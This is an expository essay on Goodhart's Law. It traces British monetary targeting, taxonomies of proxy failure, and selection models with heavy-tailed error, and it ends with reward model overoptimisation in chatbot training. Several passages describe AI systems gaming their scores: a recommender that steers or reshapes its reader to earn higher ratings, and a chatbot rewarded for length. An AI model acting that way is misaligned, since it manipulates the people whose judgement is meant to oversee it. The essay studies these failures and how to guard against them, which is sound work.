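# Goodhart's Law, deference, and agents that stabilise their environment

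## What Goodhart's Law says and why it matters for deference

Goodhart's Law is the claim that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people use it to control the thing it measures. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then advising the Bank of England, coined it in 1975 as a joke about monetary policy. The idea has since spread well beyond central banking, because many institutions use stand-ins for what they want. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and designers of machines use a numerical score in place of what they want the machine to achieve.

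A judgement can also be a stand-in. Someone who follows a doctor's advice relies on the doctor's opinion as a guide to what is good for them, and a machine that follows its users' verdicts relies on theirs. People form such opinions under particular conditions, and acting on them may change those conditions. Goodhart's Law, which began as a remark about the money supply, is therefore relevant to deference, the practice of letting someone else's judgement settle a decision.

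### Money in Britain, 1970 to 1987

At the end of the 1960s, the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether anyone could predict how much money the British public would choose to hold. This mattered for inflation because, if people's money holdings have a stable relation to their incomes and to interest rates, a central bank that slows the growth of money should also slow the growth of prices and of incomes in cash terms. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?*, a memoir, that the 1970 estimates showed a fairly stable relation for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that also included interest-bearing bank deposits.

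The Bank used this finding to argue for reform. Since 1939 the authorities had more or less continuously ordered the main banks to limit lending. If changes in interest rates were enough to control money, these orders were unnecessary, and the authorities gave them up in 1971. Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the £M3 equation failed within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart thought the reform was a large part of the explanation, because banks that were now free to compete offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Such deposits add to £M3 without anyone spending more. The estimates came from a period with lending controls, and the Bank had used them to justify removing those controls.

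The equation for M1 held up. Similar equations went wrong in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. This pattern was behind Goodhart's remark, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later entry on the term, Goodhart described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

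The modesty is fair, because central banks had each chosen the measure with the steadiest record up to that date, and a measure chosen that way will be somewhat less steady afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. An oil shock and a property boom had also disturbed the economy. The international pattern therefore suggests that trying to control a measure itself makes it less reliable, but cannot show by how much.

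Britain had no published monetary target when Goodhart spoke, although *The 1981 Budget*, a historical study, traces unpublished ones back to the late 1960s. Britain began publishing targets in 1976, and the Conservative government elected in 1979 made £M3 central to its plan to reduce inflation. Goodhart and others at the Bank warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was too unreliable to support this policy. The Budget speech of 26 March 1980, recorded in Hansard, nonetheless set a target range of 7 to 11 per cent a year for £M3 growth, and the accompanying *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* aimed to reduce that growth to about 6 per cent by 1983–84.

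A scheme that officials nicknamed the corset complicated the figures. It capped the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, and banks had learned to route business around it, so the recorded figures understated the credit in the economy. When the authorities removed the corset in the summer of 1980, that business returned to the figures, and £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than twice what the Bank of England had forecast. The Bank's *Economic commentary* of March 1981 put £M3 growth over the year to February at 20 per cent, or about 17.5 per cent after allowing for the corset. M1 grew by 8.5 per cent.

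Inflation still fell, from a peak above 20 per cent to around 3 per cent by the autumn of 1986. In a lecture that October, printed in the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor admitted that £M3 had met only two of its last six annual targets, one of them after the government had raised the range. A table in Hansard for 22 January 1988 shows that the ratio of national output to broad money rose from 2.56 in 1974 to 3.67 in 1980, then fell to 2.64 by 1986. Anyone who read the money figures of the 1980s as if the relation of the 1970s still held would have predicted inflation that did not occur. The government gave up its explicit target for broad money in the Budget of 17 March 1987, according to Hansard.

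The Governor blamed the end of exchange and lending controls and the competition this set off among lenders, not targeting as such. On this account, the British case supports a limited version of the law. The relation between money and incomes depended on circumstances that changed, partly because of policies the relation had helped to justify. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the pressure of the target itself.

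### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known wording of Goodhart's Law comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written something very close to it the year before in a chapter on accountability. The paper gives the example of the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from the grade about a particular student.

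Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had independently reached a similar conclusion. He argued in 1976 that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police forces under pressure to solve more crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist who studied the practice believed that many of these confessions were false. The practice harmed both the accuracy of the crime statistics and the administration of justice. Campbell also thought that achievement tests could be good indicators of schooling when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when they aimed at the tests. This adds to Strathern's slogan the condition under which the measure works.

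Also in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the related argument that has most influenced economics. Economists estimate how people behave from past data and then use the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. But people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relationships that the estimates describe. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, rests on a theory of rational choice, which Goodhart's remark lacked. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart accepts that the two share a core but argues that his law is somewhat broader, because those who set a target also want to be able to announce success. To do so, they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

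### Goals, proxies and optimisation pressure

In all these cases there is a goal, meaning what someone actually wants, and a proxy, meaning the measure, score or judgement that they optimise in its place. For the British government low inflation was the goal and the growth of £M3 was the proxy. In formulas G stands for the goal and M for the proxy, and the difference between them is the discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that

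M = G + ξ.

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A system recommends articles to a reader, who rates each one out of ten. The ratings are the system's score, so it recommends the article it predicts the reader will rate highest. M is the rating, and G is how much the article is really worth to the reader, by the standards the reader held when joining the service. Suppose a careful piece of reporting is worth 7 and the reader rates it 7. A column that flatters the reader's opinions is worth 4, but the reader rates it 9, so its discrepancy is 5.

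Whether such columns matter depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the system selects its options, or chooses its actions, for a high value of the proxy. If it picks the highest-rated of three articles from a decent newspaper, the ratings will probably serve the reader well. If it picks from ten million, it will find the flattering column and many like it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes this as optimisation amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. It lists four mechanisms that can cause this, which the next section covers. The result is over-optimisation, which means pushing the proxy past the point where more of it stops helping the goal or starts to harm it.

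Nobody knows G before reading the article, so choices have to rest on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An article with an even chance of being worth 8 or 2 has an expected value of 5. Anyone who uses a proxy is estimating the expected G for a given M. That estimate can be right for articles in general but badly wrong for an article chosen because its predicted rating was the highest of ten million.

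### Deference as the use of a proxy

To defer is to decide by another party's judgement instead of one's own. The example contains two cases. A reader who opens whatever the system puts at the top of the page defers to the system about what to read. The system has no standard of quality apart from the ratings, so it defers to the reader about what was good. In the second case the reader is an overseer, the person or group whose judgement a machine is supposed to follow.

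Someone who defers wants G and acts on M, where M is now another party's opinion. There are often excellent reasons to defer, above all that the other party knows more. Deferring is worthwhile when following their judgement has at least as high an expected value as following one's own, and a later section gives the exact condition. But the grounds for expecting this usually come from ordinary cases, such as articles that journalists wrote without this reader's ratings in mind. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a human certainly could not anticipate problems in proposals that an optimiser had selected because they looked good to that human. If they are right, a machine that copied its overseer's judgement perfectly would have the same problem, and so would an overseer who was honest and well informed about everyday cases.

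Unlike a statistic, an overseer can correct the agent. A reader who notices that the columns have become flattering can say so or rate them lower. £M3 could not do this, although the officials who watched it could consult other figures, and did. This ability to correct is a large part of the case for having machines defer to people. But it is fragile, because the overseer is part of the environment, which here means everything the agent can affect. Demski and Garrabrant compare a capable machine trying to help a person with an adult trying to help a toddler. The adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way.

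### Changing the reader, and three ways to stabilise

The recommender can raise its ratings by finding better articles, which raises G along with M. It can also find articles that merely earn high ratings from the reader's current tastes, which raises only ξ. Or it can change the reader. Long exposure to outraged columns might leave someone who gives 9 to every one of them, which would make high ratings easier to get. Demski and Garrabrant give a starker case, in which a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences has an incentive to hand out a drug that makes people want only the drug.

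Steering here means changing the environment because the change raises the agent's own score. A recommender can also change its reader without steering, and some of those changes are desirable. Good articles on statistics, for example, may teach someone to rate sloppy ones lower. Because the definition depends on the reason for the change, steering is hard to detect from outside. A system might recommend the same series of articles whether or not it was steering.

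Several lines of research have proposed, in different terms, that machines should avoid this sort of influence. But a system that declined to change the reader to improve its ratings might still over-optimise, because the flattering column was available before anyone changed the reader.

"Stabilising" is a convenient label for the proposals, which do not belong to a single theory, and it covers three policies. A system can refrain from steering, so that it never changes the reader to get higher ratings. It can preserve the conditions under which a proxy works, which may require action, such as warning a reader whose ratings have started to follow the headlines. Or it can regulate a quantity within a range, as a thermostat does with temperature, perhaps keeping the reader's time on the service between twenty and forty minutes a day.

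An agent can follow one of these policies without following another. A recommender might keep reading time within its range by making the reader dependent on the service, which is regulating by steering. When the British authorities lifted the lending controls in 1971, they did not preserve the conditions behind their estimates. The Bank had serious reasons for wanting to end the controls, because it thought they were harming the banking system and becoming less effective. The band of 7 to 11 per cent for £M3 was an attempt at regulation, but £M3 was the proxy.

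## Four ways a proxy parts from its goal

The recommender's ratings can mislead it by chance (regressional failure), on articles unlike any the reader has rated before (extremal), because the recommender itself influences the reader (causal), or because a publisher exploits the ratings (adversarial). These names come from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018).

In their setting, a system can be in many states. A regulator wants states with a high value of the goal G but can observe only the proxy M, so it permits only states where M reaches a threshold c. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. In the running example, a state is an article at the top of the reader's page, and the regulator is the company that runs the service. Raising c from 7 to 9 increases the optimisation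 pressure.

### Failures that need only selection

Regressional failure occurs because anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The simple model is M = G + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution. Suppose an attractive photograph adds a point or two to an article's rating and a dull one takes as much away, whatever the quality of the writing. Articles rated 9 will have more than their share of attractive photographs, so on average they will be worth less than 9. They will still be worth more than articles rated 7, so the company is right to follow the ratings.

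Every inexact measure has this flaw, so some people doubt that it belongs under Goodhart's Law. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest candidate will probably not be the best, but if taller players are better on average, height remains as good a guide among the very tall as before. The essay suggests keeping the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error. The objection seems right by Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition, since the relationship between height and ability doesn't collapse. Regressional failure is still a useful baseline, and if the noise produces more extreme values than a bell curve would, the benefit of selecting harder can shrink to nothing.

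Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches states very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, the relationship follows one rule up to some value a and another rule above it:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

The values a = 8, x = 0 and y = −5 fit both the careful reporting, rated 7 and worth 7, and the flattering column, rated 9 but worth 4. If ordinary newspaper articles never score above 8, nobody who studied the reader's past ratings would have found the second rule. In the other version, model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but someone has learned a simplified form of it from a narrow range of cases. A recommender might learn that readers prefer articles with two charts to articles with one, and predict a perfect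 score for an article with sixty.

The two kinds are easy to confuse because in both a high proxy value overstates the goal. As the pressure increases, though, articles with higher ratings always have higher expected worth under bell-curve noise, whereas in the regime-change example, moving from an article rated 8 to one rated 9 loses four points of worth. The two kinds also need different remedies. From more ratings of ordinary articles, the company could learn how much to discount for photographs, but not what happens above 8.

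*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) expresses the difference as the angle between the direction in which the proxy improves fastest and the direction in which the goal does. Small improvements in the proxy help the goal if the angle is less than 90 degrees, though less efficiently than aiming at the goal itself, and harm it if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten noisy data points, with its fit to those points as the proxy and its fit to new data as the goal. For the first ten passes through the data, the angle was below 90 degrees and both fits improved. After that, the angle rose above 90 degrees and the fit to new data got worse.

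Regressional and extremal failure can both arise from selection alone, without anyone changing the environment.

### Causal failure

Causal failure occurs only when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between proxy and goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many in one area that they slow the wind and invalidate the model.

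The recommender can do the same to its reader. At first, an article's worth affects the reader's reaction, which determines the rating. If the recommender supplies outraged columns until the reader gives every one a 9, the reaction no longer depends on the worth. In the simple model, the regulator fixes a variable X that lies between G and M, which makes G and M independent.

In two other versions, a regulator either sets the proxy directly, as the recommender would if it filled in the ratings itself, or acts on something that influences both goal and proxy. Suppose readers get more out of articles, and rate them higher, when they have time to spare. Delivering everything on Sunday mornings would remove that source of variation, so photographs would account for more of the remaining variation in ratings. The reader might be better off, but the ratings would be a worse guide to further improvement.

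Causal failure is broader than steering, because it can happen when nobody is trying to improve the measure. The windmill builder slowed the wind, but not to improve a score. The British authorities probably made the money figures less reliable when they lifted lending controls in 1971, but they did not lift the controls to improve those figures.

Causal failure is also different from having false beliefs about causes. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) explains that a regulator who misunderstands the causal structure can suffer regressional or extremal failure without changing anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies models that score a chatbot's answers, uses the term "causal" more loosely. In its example, informative answers tend to be long, the scoring model learns to reward length, and selecting by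 score produces longer answers that are no better. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this is selection with an overlooked common cause. A system that left its environment alone would therefore avoid causal failure in the strict sense but could still choose answers for their length.

### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure requires a second party, the agent, whose goal differs from the regulator's. In one form, the agent knows which proxy the regulator will use and selects accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's proxy as M_R = G_R + X and the agent's as M_A = G_A · X, where X is whatever raises the regulator's proxy without serving the regulator's goal.

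Suppose a publisher with a large archive wants readers to support a new airport. Let X be how flattering a column is compared with the average, and G_A how favourable it is to the airport. The product of X and G_A is high both for flattering columns that favour the airport and for unflattering columns that oppose it, so the publisher offers the recommender both. As a whole, the columns on offer do not favour the airport. But the recommender picks the flattering ones, so the reader sees only columns that favour the airport.

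In the other form, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive, which makes the agent want a high M_R in addition to whatever it wanted before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the company paid writers according to their ratings, one writer might offer a prize to readers who give tens, which changes the environment. Another might just submit the most flattering of their old columns. Adversarial failure therefore always needs a second party but can arise from selection alone. The publisher changed which articles were on offer, but only by choosing from its archive, and it did not change how the reader responds to any article.

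### A case that fits two kinds

The same act can count as a causal or an adversarial failure, depending on the role of the person who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, so the grades no longer measure what the students have learned. The failure is causal if the teacher is the regulator, who wanted the students to learn and used grades to check. It is adversarial if the teacher works for a school board that judges teachers by their students' grades.

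Suppose the recommender has made the reader easier to please. This failure is harder to classify. If the recommender is merely the company's tool, the company has acted on the reader and the failure is causal. If it is an agent that the company gave an incentive in the form of a score, the failure is a cobra effect. The reader's history would look the same in both cases. The classification depends on whether the recommender has a goal of its own, which the taxonomy cannot determine.

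This suggests that "adversarial" describes the origin of a failure rather than a fourth mechanism. Manheim says much the same in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, arguing that failures among several parties are all failures that a single party could suffer, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination. Fronsdal revises the scheme accordingly, classifying failures by how the proxy diverges from the goal and, separately, by whether an agent with an opposing goal is exploiting the gap. Fronsdal also divides causal failure into tampering, where the agent changes the environment, and generalisation, where something else does. The teacher tampers with the grades in both versions of the story. Fronsdal leaves open whether anyone can reliably tell honest optimisation from deliberate exploitation, but a rule against tampering would not require making that distinction.

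### Later schemes

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz also tries to improve the taxonomy, starting from what the decision-maker got wrong. The paper represents a decision as a diagram in which arrows run from the action to the goal and from the goal to the measure. People can be mistaken about which arrows exist (structure), how strongly and in what way one thing affects another (function), or the chance events that also play a part (randomness). Researchers who developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease may have made an error of structure, if the plaques are only a symptom. The old advice to keep small children away from allergens was an error of function, because exposure turned out to protect them. Planners who underestimate how often very severe accidents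 happen make an error of randomness.

The typology also classifies failures by when the belief became false. It may have been false from the start, the world may have changed since, or the decision-maker's own action may have made it false. Mateusz calls the last a non-interference failure, and it is the closest match to Manheim and Garrabrant's windmills. An appendix instead places causal failure under structure, because it uses Garrabrant's earlier definition, which concerned correlations with no causal link behind them.

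Mateusz counts something as a failure only if the decision-maker, knowing the outcome, would see that they should have acted differently. On this definition, all failures come from ignorance or limited computation. A company that expected the effect of photographs but still chose the highest-rated article would not have failed. This fits the objection that regressional failure is not really an instance of Goodhart's Law.

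In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns from data without taking account of the causal structure behind them will end up with a proxy that departs from the goal. They distinguish three structures. The first is ordinary confounding, in which a further factor influences two things and makes them look directly connected. The second is a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and the third is a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Their question is about what a learner fails to know, so their result does not depend on the learner changing anything.

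### Whether there is a true goal to miss

All these schemes assume a goal G that the proxy can fail to match. The running example defines G by the reader's original standards, but those may never have been definite enough to rank ten million articles.

Some researchers who study how machines might learn human values go further and deny that people have a single set of true values. A person is a physical system, and inferring their preferences requires first choosing a model that separates what they want from their mistakes and habits. Several models can fit equally well, even when the exact state of the person's brain is known. On one model, the reader wants to be well informed and has a weakness for flattery. On another, the reader wants to be entertained and only claims to care about being informed. Both models rank ordinary newspaper articles in much the same way, but the flattering column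 is worth 4 on the first and 9 on the second.

On this relative account, heavy optimisation is dangerous because it leads to cases where reasonable models of a person disagree, and perhaps to cases where it no longer makes sense to describe the person as having preferences. A machine would do wrong if it modelled people in ways they object to, or settled disagreements between the models in a way they dislike. This is circular, since the machine has to consult people's preferences to decide how to work out their preferences. Defenders accept the circularity because they think nothing more basic is available. The account also favours staying near familiar situations, which is a drawback because many worthwhile changes lead to unfamiliar ones.

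The goal can also move towards the proxy, which Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, calls value capture. It occurs when someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings present a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. Nguyen gives the example of a relative's two friends, who spent a European holiday skipping operas and cancelling dinners because their fitness trackers had not recorded enough steps.

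Nguyen distinguishes capture from responding to incentives. When a magazine began to rank American law schools, administrators had to pursue a higher rank whatever they valued, but many applicants seem to have started caring about the rankings directly. Someone who uses a measure but keeps checking whether it serves their goal is not captured either. For example, they might count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they do not. People can also be captured without noticing. An academic may sincerely profess a love of truth but judge every article by its citations.

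Nguyen's complaint about capture is that people live better with values they have adjusted through experience, and a standardised measure discourages this adjustment. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable trying to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, then began to look for elegant climbs and enjoyed them. The complaint cannot simply be that the person misses a goal, because once a reader values whatever earns a high rating, the rating and the goal no longer differ. It also does not depend on coercion, since people often buy step counters to be motivated by them. Nguyen does not hold that capture is always wrong, because clear, shared values are also convenient, and sometimes worth the drawbacks.

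### When a partial measure does harm

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse. The paper starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020, in which the state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. The goal G depends on all of these features, while the proxy M depends on only some. Every feature has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, increasing one feature eventually means reducing another.

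In this model, a process that converges on the highest possible M drives every feature that M omits to its minimum. If any omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that M includes. This would raise M, so M could not have been at its maximum.

Whether this is harmful depends on G and on the starting point. In Neth's example, G is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and resources limit the two so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither below zero. G is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that measures only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so G is about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if it started with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

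Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness, which says roughly that nobody can keep trading one feature for another indefinitely without G falling below any given level. Neth objects that this is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and in the second case they could not. It is also too strong, since it excludes any G that has a limit to how bad things can get. Neth offers two replacements:

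- Minimal Balance: in every possible state where G is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising M then never achieves the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. Maximising M then eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

The starting point with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance, and the one with 2 of each does not.

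These conditions also make the dispute about true values less important, because neither requires a unique numerical G. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete. If every plausible model of a reader's values satisfies Actual Balance for the same omitted feature, then maximising the ratings will eventually do harm according to all of them, so nobody has to decide which model is correct.

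The argument is more limited than the title suggests. It concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins. It also assumes an optimiser with enough control to push features to their limits. Neth accepts that proxies can be useful when people do not optimise them too hard, but regards the result as a vindication of Nguyen's complaint. It vindicates only part of that complaint, because the model holds G fixed and so shows what people lose by the standards they had before capture. It does not explain why those standards should still count once people have given them up. That explanation has to come from Nguyen's argument about adjusting values to experience.

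Neth also considers ways to avoid the harm. Requiring an agent's preferences to be consistent does not help, because an agent can consistently pursue something terrible. Switching to a new proxy whenever the old one starts to fail would work in theory, but the version Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved requires knowing how much each feature matters in each state, and anyone who knew that would hardly need a proxy. Neth's most modest suggestion is to optimise until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better measure. This requires only a sense of whether G is rising or falling, though even that is hard to get when the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. It is harder still if the optimiser has changed the person judging, since a reader who has come to love outraged columns, for example, may see no reason to stop.

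## Models of selection: noise and tails

Regressional or extremal failure can occur even when a company only selects from a fixed collection of articles. In that case, the worth of the highest scorers depends on the discrepancy ξ, in particular on how often it takes extreme values and whether it tends to be larger for bad articles than for good ones.

The calculations below measure worth and score relative to the average article, so G = 0 means average. Scores in these calculations have no upper limit, unlike marks out of ten.

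### A normal discrepancy

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is M = G + ξ. Because G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, a known score m gives no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. Their expected values must add up to m, so

E[G | M = m] = m/2.

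The densities give the same answer. The joint density at G = g and ξ = m − g is proportional to e^(−g²/2) · e^(−(m−g)²/2), which is a constant times e^(−(g−m/2)²). As a function of g, this is a bell curve centred on m/2 with variance 1/2. If G and ξ have different variances, the expected worth is m times Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

An article with a score of 4 therefore has an expected worth of 2, so anyone who took the score at face value would expect twice as much as they got. Selecting harder still helps, because an article that scores exactly 6 has an expected worth of 3. About one article in 430 scores 4 or more, and about one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. The company can correct for the exaggeration by halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking.

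### A heavy-tailed discrepancy

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Suppose G stays standard normal but ξ now has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled version of what statisticians call Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This ξ also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between score and worth is 0.71 in both cases. Numerical integration gives these expected values of G:

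| Score m | Normal ξ | Heavy-tailed ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 0.25 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is as good as the normal one or slightly better. Beyond that, an article's expected worth falls as its score rises, back towards 0, the average of the whole collection. In an article that scores 8, about 7.5 points are error.

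An article can score 8 by being average and having a discrepancy of 8, or by having a worth of 4 and a discrepancy of 4. When both distributions are normal, the even split is far more likely, because two fairly rare events together are far more likely than one extremely rare one. With the heavy tail, an average article with a discrepancy of 8 is only about 4,000 times less likely than an average article with no discrepancy, while the even split is about 860,000 times less likely, so nearly all the articles that score 8 do so through error alone.

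The result depends on how heavy the tail of ξ is compared with the tail of G. If G had the same heavy-tailed distribution as ξ, the symmetry argument would apply again and the expected worth would be m/2 for every score m.

### Weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such pairs of distributions. They keep the fraction α of options with the highest scores and study ρ_α, the correlation between G and M within that fraction, as α shrinks towards 0. The Goodhart effect is weak if ρ_α goes to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if ρ_α becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. With G and ξ independent, they prove the following:

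- If both are normal, ρ_α goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ is exponential, ρ_α is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold and the expected worth stops changing.
- If G is uniform and ξ follows a power law, ρ_α becomes negative. The expected worth rises, then falls back to where it started.
- If both follow power laws, ρ_α goes to 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative when the discrepancy has.

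In the exponential case, raising the threshold by one point cuts every article's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of articles that pass stays the same. Their expected worth therefore levels off, though it may do so at a good value. By their formula, an exponential discrepancy with a mean of 0.1 leaves the expected worth at 0.90, compared with 0.5 for an article picked at random.

In the normal case, a near-zero correlation between score and worth can be a poor sign of trouble. As the threshold m rises, the correlation among the articles that pass it shrinks, but their expected worth keeps growing. At a high threshold, most of these articles score just above m, so their scores hardly vary, while their worth still has a standard deviation of about 0.7. When both variances are 1, the correlation is roughly √2/m, or 0.14 at a threshold of 10.

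El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be when the goal is uniform and the discrepancy follows a power law. If the correlation across all options is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. Under this rule, one could discard only about half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and keep the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Keeping the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are specific to that pair of distributions. In another of their examples, where goal and discrepancy both follow power laws, the same rule would put the limit at about one option in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million.

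Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found a similar division for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. If worth is bounded and independent of the error, then as N grows, the expected worth of the chosen answer approaches the maximum under normal errors, levels off under errors with exponential tails, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for log-normal errors had suggested that worth rises, falls and then rises to a new high, which they left as an open puzzle. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so by the 2026 theorem the second rise must eventually end.

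### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence between ξ and G is a strong assumption. The flattery that makes a column overrated may also make it worth less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which dependence lets selection drive the expected goal to minus infinity, even though ξ has mean zero and the same variance at every value of G. Only the thickness of ξ's tail varies, and it is thickest where G is lowest.

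Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence altogether and add a fourth outcome, the benign one. They define the outcomes by what happens among options with M > m as m rises:

| Outcome | Correlation of G and M | Expected value of G |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | stays positive | goes to the highest possible value |
| Benign | goes to zero | goes to the highest possible value |
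| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the highest |
| Strong | no condition | goes to the lowest possible value |

The 2025 definitions class the normal case as benign, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang counted it as a very weak effect. They also change the meaning of "strong". With a uniform goal and an independent power-law discrepancy, further selection does harm, so the effect was strong by the 2024 definition. It is weak by the 2025 definitions because the expected worth returns only to the average, not to the minimum. The term "strong Goodhart effect" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which definition they mean.

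The sign of ξ is a smaller source of confusion. Majka and El-Mhamdi introduce their model as G = M + ξ, where ξ is what must be added to the proxy to get the goal, but their proofs use M = G + ξ, the convention followed here. Under the first convention, a badly overrated article has a large negative ξ, so the lower tail is the dangerous one.

Their first result concerns a goal and discrepancy that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For high thresholds,

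E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If the variance a is larger than the variance b, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance c, so the effect is benign. If a is smaller than b, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, and selecting for M lowers G without limit. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal across all options, so a check on ordinary articles should expose it.

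In their second result, the goal is exponential, with a minimum of 0, and the discrepancy has a power-law tail but tends to be huge only when the goal is close to 0. The expected goal then falls to its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the power law's decay rate. A larger b means a lighter tail, so here a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. This comes from the way they tied ξ to G and is not a general rule, but it shows that the tail of the discrepancy alone is not enough to judge the danger.

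Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if they depend on worth. Gui and colleagues prove that if such errors spread most widely at one level of worth, extreme selection ends up at that level. If the worst articles have the most erratic scores, the highest-scoring article of a very large number will probably be one of the worst. In their simulations, one proxy that failed in this way still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it might have passed a test of how well it ordered typical answers.

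### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train chatbots know that their scores are imperfect, and they usually add a safeguard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop the chatbot from straying into answers the reward model misjudges, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

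KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the new and the reference policy give to answer x.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a policy's divergence from a reference policy can fail completely. If the scores of the reference policy's answers are heavy-tailed, then however high the target score and however small the permitted divergence, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target. If the heavy tail comes from error and true worth is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference policy.

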